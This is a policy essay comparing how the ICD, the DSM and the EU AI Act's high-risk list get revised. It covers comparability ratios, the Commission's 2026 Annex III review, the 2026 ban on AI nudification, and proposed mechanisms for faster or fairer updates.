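Statisticians revise the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) about every 10 to 20 years, according to *Comparability ratio*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. New diseases may need codes sooner, so the World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a block of empty codes for emergencies. In early 2020, within weeks of the first reports of the new coronavirus, it assigned one of these codes, U07.1, to the disease. It soon added U07.2 for patients diagnosed without a positive test, so doctors without test kits could still record COVID-19.

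WHO could act this quickly because the codes took little work to adopt. A clerk typed a different code, which hospital computers were already supposed to accept, and nobody had to redesign a product or pay for an audit.

Ordinary changes to the ICD take longer. Anyone who registers on WHO's website can propose one, with evidence, and expert committees review the proposals. WHO makes small changes every year, but it makes changes that would disturb international statistics only in releases several years apart.

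The American Psychiatric Association has mostly revised the DSM, its diagnostic manual, in large editions. Nineteen years passed between the fourth (1994) and the fifth (2013). The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers by a committee that wants to change this. Under the committee's plan, which Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) describes in detail, the DSM would become an online manual that the association updates continuously, in regular rounds of proposals.

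The committee also wants to leave room for future knowledge. Each assessment would include a part for biological measures such as brain scans and blood tests, although only Alzheimer's disease has any that are good enough for routine diagnosis. A doctor who knew little about a patient could record a broad category such as psychosis and choose a more specific diagnosis later.

Awais Aftab, the psychiatrist who wrote the article, welcomes much of the plan but worries about those broad categories. The committee expects doctors to record them with existing codes for "unspecified" disorders, which earlier editions treated as almost second-class. Aftab writes that clinicians use these codes often because the manual has no name for much of the distress they see. He also objects that the DSM gives poorly tested diagnoses the same standing as well-established ones, and wants it to indicate the evidence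 for each. Indicating the evidence would matter even more in a continually revised manual, because researchers would have had less time to test new entries.

Continuous revision also makes records harder to compare over time. If the association changed the definition of depression in March and a clinic recorded more cases in April, the increase could be due to a change in the patients or to the new definition.

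### A trend that came from a code change

American statisticians measured this effect when they replaced the ICD's ninth revision with the tenth in 1999. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) used a large sample of death certificates from 1996. Coders classified each death under both revisions. The comparability ratio for each cause is the number of deaths under the new revision divided by the number under the old one.

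Coders classified the same set of deaths under both revisions. They attributed 19,121 to Alzheimer's disease under the old revision and 29,707 under the new one, so the ratio was about 1.55.

Those figures were preliminary. In CDC's final table, the ratio is 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease, the highest of any cause listed, and 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, the lowest. Many others are close to 1. The ratio for homicide is 1.002 because the revision hardly changed which deaths counted as homicides.

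Fewer deaths were attributed to pneumonia because the rules for choosing a single cause changed. Under both revisions, a clerk passes over pneumonia if it was obviously a consequence of another condition on the certificate, but the tenth revision applies this rule to many more conditions. Suppose a woman with a wasting disease catches pneumonia and dies. The clerk might have counted her as a pneumonia death under the old rules, but would be more likely to choose the wasting disease under the new ones.

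Anyone who ignored the ratio could get even the direction of a trend wrong. Suppose a state recorded 1,000 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 750 in 1999. Under the new rules, the 1998 count would have been about 697, so deaths rose by about 7.5% even though the recorded count fell by 25%. Likewise, a state whose recorded Alzheimer's deaths went from 1,000 to 1,581 would have had no real increase.

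CDC recommends adjusting the 1998 rates in this way before comparing them with the 1999 rates. It also warns that the ratios may not suit a single age group or race, because they are averages for the whole population. The ratios measure only the net effect, so a ratio could be near 1 even if many deaths moved into a category and just as many moved out.

Despite these problems, Anderson and colleagues consider revisions essential to keep up with medicine, though costly for the federal government and the states. The tenth revision has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in the ninth.

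### Who can change the AI Act's lists?

Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add or reword a use in Annex III only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the systems already listed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). The article doesn't specify whether a new use must match the most dangerous entry or only the least dangerous, which leaves the Commission some discretion.

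The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when it judges the risk. Some resemble the facets in the previous section, such as how autonomously a system acts and how easily somebody can reverse the result. The Commission must also consider whether people can avoid the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer, and whether existing EU law already protects them. It has to weigh a system's benefits when it changes the list, but benefits don't count when a provider classifies a system.

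The Commission can remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and if its removal doesn't lower the overall protection under EU law.

The Commission adds or removes a use by adopting a delegated act, a rule it makes with powers lent by the Parliament and the Council. Under the European Union's Omnibus, either institution has three months to block the act and can extend that period by another three. The table lists the procedure for each kind of change, with the review dates from the European Commission's *Article 112*.

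| Change | Who can make it | When the Commission must review the need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Add, reword or remove a use in an existing area | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Every year |
| Add an area or widen one | The Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Add or change a ban | The Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act | Every year |

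The limit to existing areas matters for products that lawmakers didn't foresee when they drew up the list. A companion chatbot, for example, doesn't fit easily into employment, policing or any of the other areas. If the Commission decided that the chatbot fitted none of them, it would have to propose a law to add it to the list.

The Omnibus changed neither Article 7 nor Article 112, but it postponed the section of the Act that contains Article 7. artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore lists Article 7 as applying to Annex III from 2 December 2027. If that reading is right, the Commission must review the Annex III list every year until then but can't add to it. Its power to amend the list runs for five years from August 2024, so two-thirds of that period would pass before it could use the power. The period renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

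### The first yearly review

The European Commission adopted its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials questioned the member states, read 547 replies to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor. They proposed no change to Annex III.

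The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were a year old when the review came out. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or came under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission examined about 30% more closely, and a third of these, roughly 380, probably belonged to the areas of Annex III. Many already matched a listed use, but "a considerable number" did not clearly match any. Many of the unmatched incidents were political disinformation campaigns, often with faked videos.

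Several uses that earlier sections found were not on the list, including tenant screening and car insurance, came up in the consultation. The Commission promised to monitor them, along with debt collection, AI companions and chatbots for mental support. One member state had asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be classed as high-risk. The Commission replied that medical device law covers some of them, that the Act's bans may cover the most harmful, and that most of the rest match no listed use. It wants to collect more evidence "in the coming years".

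Many member states had a good argument for thinking it was too early to change the list. Nobody had yet enforced it, and the guidelines for interpreting it were unfinished. Adding tenant screening in 2026 would not have produced any risk files before December 2027.

But part of the Commission's reasoning is circular. It expects better evidence once officials supervise high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has since postponed that supervision. Even once it starts, providers of unlisted systems won't have to keep the records that could show harm. The Commission left AI for independent learning off the list partly because it had found no incidents, and it found "scant evidence" for listing software that helps officials decide on driving or firearms licences. The lack of reports may mean these uses are safe, or that nobody is in a position to notice the harm.

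The Commission also made opinion look more settled than it was by counting everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, although some may not have had time to answer. About 20% of respondents proposed new uses, wider wording or new areas. The next review is due in 2026.

### How the 2026 bans came about

The review found one clear gap, but by then lawmakers had already agreed to close it. In some of the incidents up to May 2025, AI systems made sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Commission concluded that the Act's existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not apply, because these systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. Respondents to the 2025 consultation had also raised the problem. Yet the Omnibus that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 contained no ban on such systems,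 as PPC Land points out.

Public pressure then grew. European Newsroom reports that people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to undress others in pictures, and that the images spread especially around New Year's Eve. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026), 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission on 15 January 2026 to ban AI nudity apps. Grok's maker, xAI, introduced restrictions at about the same time.

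On 11 March the Commission confirmed in a letter that EU law did not ban such systems. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole Omnibus unless it included a ban. The Council adopted a position with the ban on 13 March, and the Parliament followed about two weeks later, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The Commission's review, which noted a "potential regulatory gap", came out 13 days after the deal.

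In June the Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament Research. The bans on making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December.

Lawmakers reached a deal about four months after New Year's Eve, and the bans applied after eleven months. That is fast for the EU, which took more than three years to adopt the AI Act. Measured from the last incidents the Commission examined, however, the process took 18 months.

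The speed also depended on luck. Lawmakers were already negotiating a bill to amend the Act, and many businesses wanted it to pass because it postponed their duties. Governments that wanted the ban could therefore hold up a bill that others needed. If the scandal had broken in September 2026, the ban would have needed a new bill.

Lawmakers settled many details in those months. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, made without their explicit consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material exempts police work and testers who check whether a system complies.

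For systems that aren't meant to make such material, the Omnibus requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This standard can become stricter as technology improves, without anyone amending the Act. But providers can't tell from the text alone exactly which safeguards to install. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the bans took effect, and the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

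On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day after the ban took effect is too soon to judge enforcement, but the sites had had since July to prepare.

### What should start a review?

Lawmakers could add a trigger that starts a review before the annual one is due. For instance, if officials recorded 50 similar incidents involving an unlisted use within six months, the Commission might have ten weeks to publish an assessment. Such a rule could have made the Commission assess nudification apps before the Grok scandal, since its data up to May 2025 already included cases involving them.

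Any number would be partly arbitrary. Aftab recalls how Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the 1973 work on homosexuality, explained why a diagnosis of depression requires five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." An arbitrary number does less harm if reaching it starts a review rather than imposing duties.

A more serious weakness of the 50-report trigger is that unfair rankings of job applicants, which seldom make the news, might never reach it, while a campaign group or a rival company could collect 50 reports about something minor. The trigger would also need an exception for rare disasters, because one incident that killed 30 people should be enough.

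A trigger based on capability tests could start a review before anyone is hurt. Officials might test every year whether ordinary AI office assistants can fill a vacancy by themselves, from the first search to the interview. Once most of them could, the Commission would have to consider whether the wording on recruitment still describes how employers choose people. The test would not measure how many employers use assistants this way, so a positive result would justify an investigation but would be weak grounds for imposing duties. An official body should run the test, because a company has little reason to look for a result that would lead to new rules for it.

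### Watching what the list leaves out

Nobody counts the systems in the AI Act's minimal-risk class, so officials can't see it grow as statisticians can with a residual category. In its review, the Commission asked national authorities to pay particular attention to systems that belong to an area of Annex III but match no listed use. The authorities could do part of this cheaply by picking 300 AI products each year from app stores and business software catalogues, and recording what each one does and which of the Act's categories it falls into. If four products in the sample screened tenants one year and 20 did the next, officials would know before anyone complained that the use was spreading.

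A sample of products would miss tools that companies build for themselves and most of what people do with general assistants. It could still show where the list of categories fits badly, much as psychiatrists' frequent use of "unspecified" codes suggests that the DSM's named diagnoses don't cover enough cases.

The Omnibus created a residual category that includes AI agents. Its Annex XIV contains codes that outside bodies use to specify which high-risk systems they are competent to check. The codes work like facets, with one describing the regulated product or biometric use and another describing the technology. The last technology code is for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI".

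The Commission can add, withdraw or move these codes in light of technical progress, without showing that a new technology is as dangerous as the listed ones. They are therefore easier to revise than Annex III, which is reasonable because the codes impose no duties on providers. But officials can't use them to find out how many hiring agents are in use, since the providers of those agents check compliance themselves and don't need an outside body to do it.

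### Petitions from the people affected

People whom a category harms or leaves out could ask for a change, as the students who objected to the subject heading "Illegal aliens" did. Lawmakers could require the Commission to respond within six months, with reasons, to any petition that has, say, 1,000 signatures or the backing of an equality body. The Commission could still refuse, but it would have to explain publicly why it kept tenant screening, for example, off the list. In its first review, the Commission answered most suggestions in groups, so people can't always tell what happened to theirs.

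Companies could also petition, and would probably be better at it. Of the 409 organisations that answered the 2025 consultation, 150 were companies and 93 were associations, while 56 were civil society groups and five were consumer organisations. Businesses had good reason to answer, since they would have to follow the rules under consultation and bear the costs. As a result, officials heard much more from them than from the people whom software might rank or refuse. Equality bodies could correct some of this imbalance, because they see complaints from many people who have never met.

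A proposal to remove a use from the list deserves the most scrutiny. Providers benefit directly from a removal, and once it takes effect they can stop keeping the records that might show it was a mistake. The Commission could reduce that danger by requiring providers to report incidents for a few years after the removal.

### Double coding and expiry dates

If the Commission rewords a use, officials could calculate a comparability ratio, the share of systems registered under the old wording that the new wording would also cover. Suppose the EU database holds 400 hiring systems and a new wording would cover only 300 of them. The ratio is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. If the database holds 330 hiring systems under the new wording a year later, the number has risen by 10% from the comparable 300, although it seems to have fallen by 17.5% from 400.

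Officials would have a harder task than the statisticians, who had a certificate for every death, because officials could recode only the systems that providers had registered. If the new wording were wider, it would cover systems missing from the database, and the ratio would be too low. Officials would then need an outside sample, such as the yearly 300 products. They can no longer compare registrations under the old and new definitions of a safety component, because the Omnibus changed the definition before any of the high-risk duties applied.

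With expiry dates, the Commission would have to decide whether each entry was still needed. For example, a use could leave Annex III after eight years unless the Commission gave reasons for renewing it. This would remove entries for products that no longer exist or no longer do harm. But some providers would delay compliance in the hope that their duties would lapse, and lobbyists could time their campaigns to the renewal decision. The Commission also misses deadlines, as it did with its guidelines on classification, so applicants could lose a protection because a renewal was late.

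Exemptions would be safer if they expired. A provider that has registered its CV tool as a "narrow procedural task" could be required to confirm this every two years, since software often gains functions with updates. Without confirmation, the exemption would lapse and the tool would be classed as high-risk. A forgotten deadline would then leave job applicants with more protection, but a small company might face the full duties because of an oversight, so officials should send a reminder first.

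### A provisional list

Speed and legal certainty conflict mainly where a new category brings expensive duties. A firm with twelve employees can't redesign its product every year, but it can probably fill in a one-page form. Lawmakers could therefore create a provisional list alongside Annex III, modelled on the ICD's emergency codes. The Commission could add a use to this list within weeks of a serious warning. For up to two years, providers would have to register their products, describe what they do and report serious incidents. They would need a risk file and a quality management system only if the use then moved to Annex III.

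Companion chatbots would be a good first candidate for the provisional list. The Commission wants evidence about them, but the AI Act requires most of their providers to supply very little. An expiry date would do little harm, because a use that left the list would only return to its previous regulatory status. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create the list, since Article 7 has no similar provision.

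Even a light procedure could go wrong. Customers might read a provisional entry as an official warning. A Commission under pressure might add entries in response to that week's news, and a provider could use the procedure to trouble a competitor. If every entry had to wait three months for objections, the list would lose most of its speed. The Parliament and the Council could instead keep the right to strike out an entry after it had taken effect. By then, the provider would have lost little more than the time spent filling in the form.
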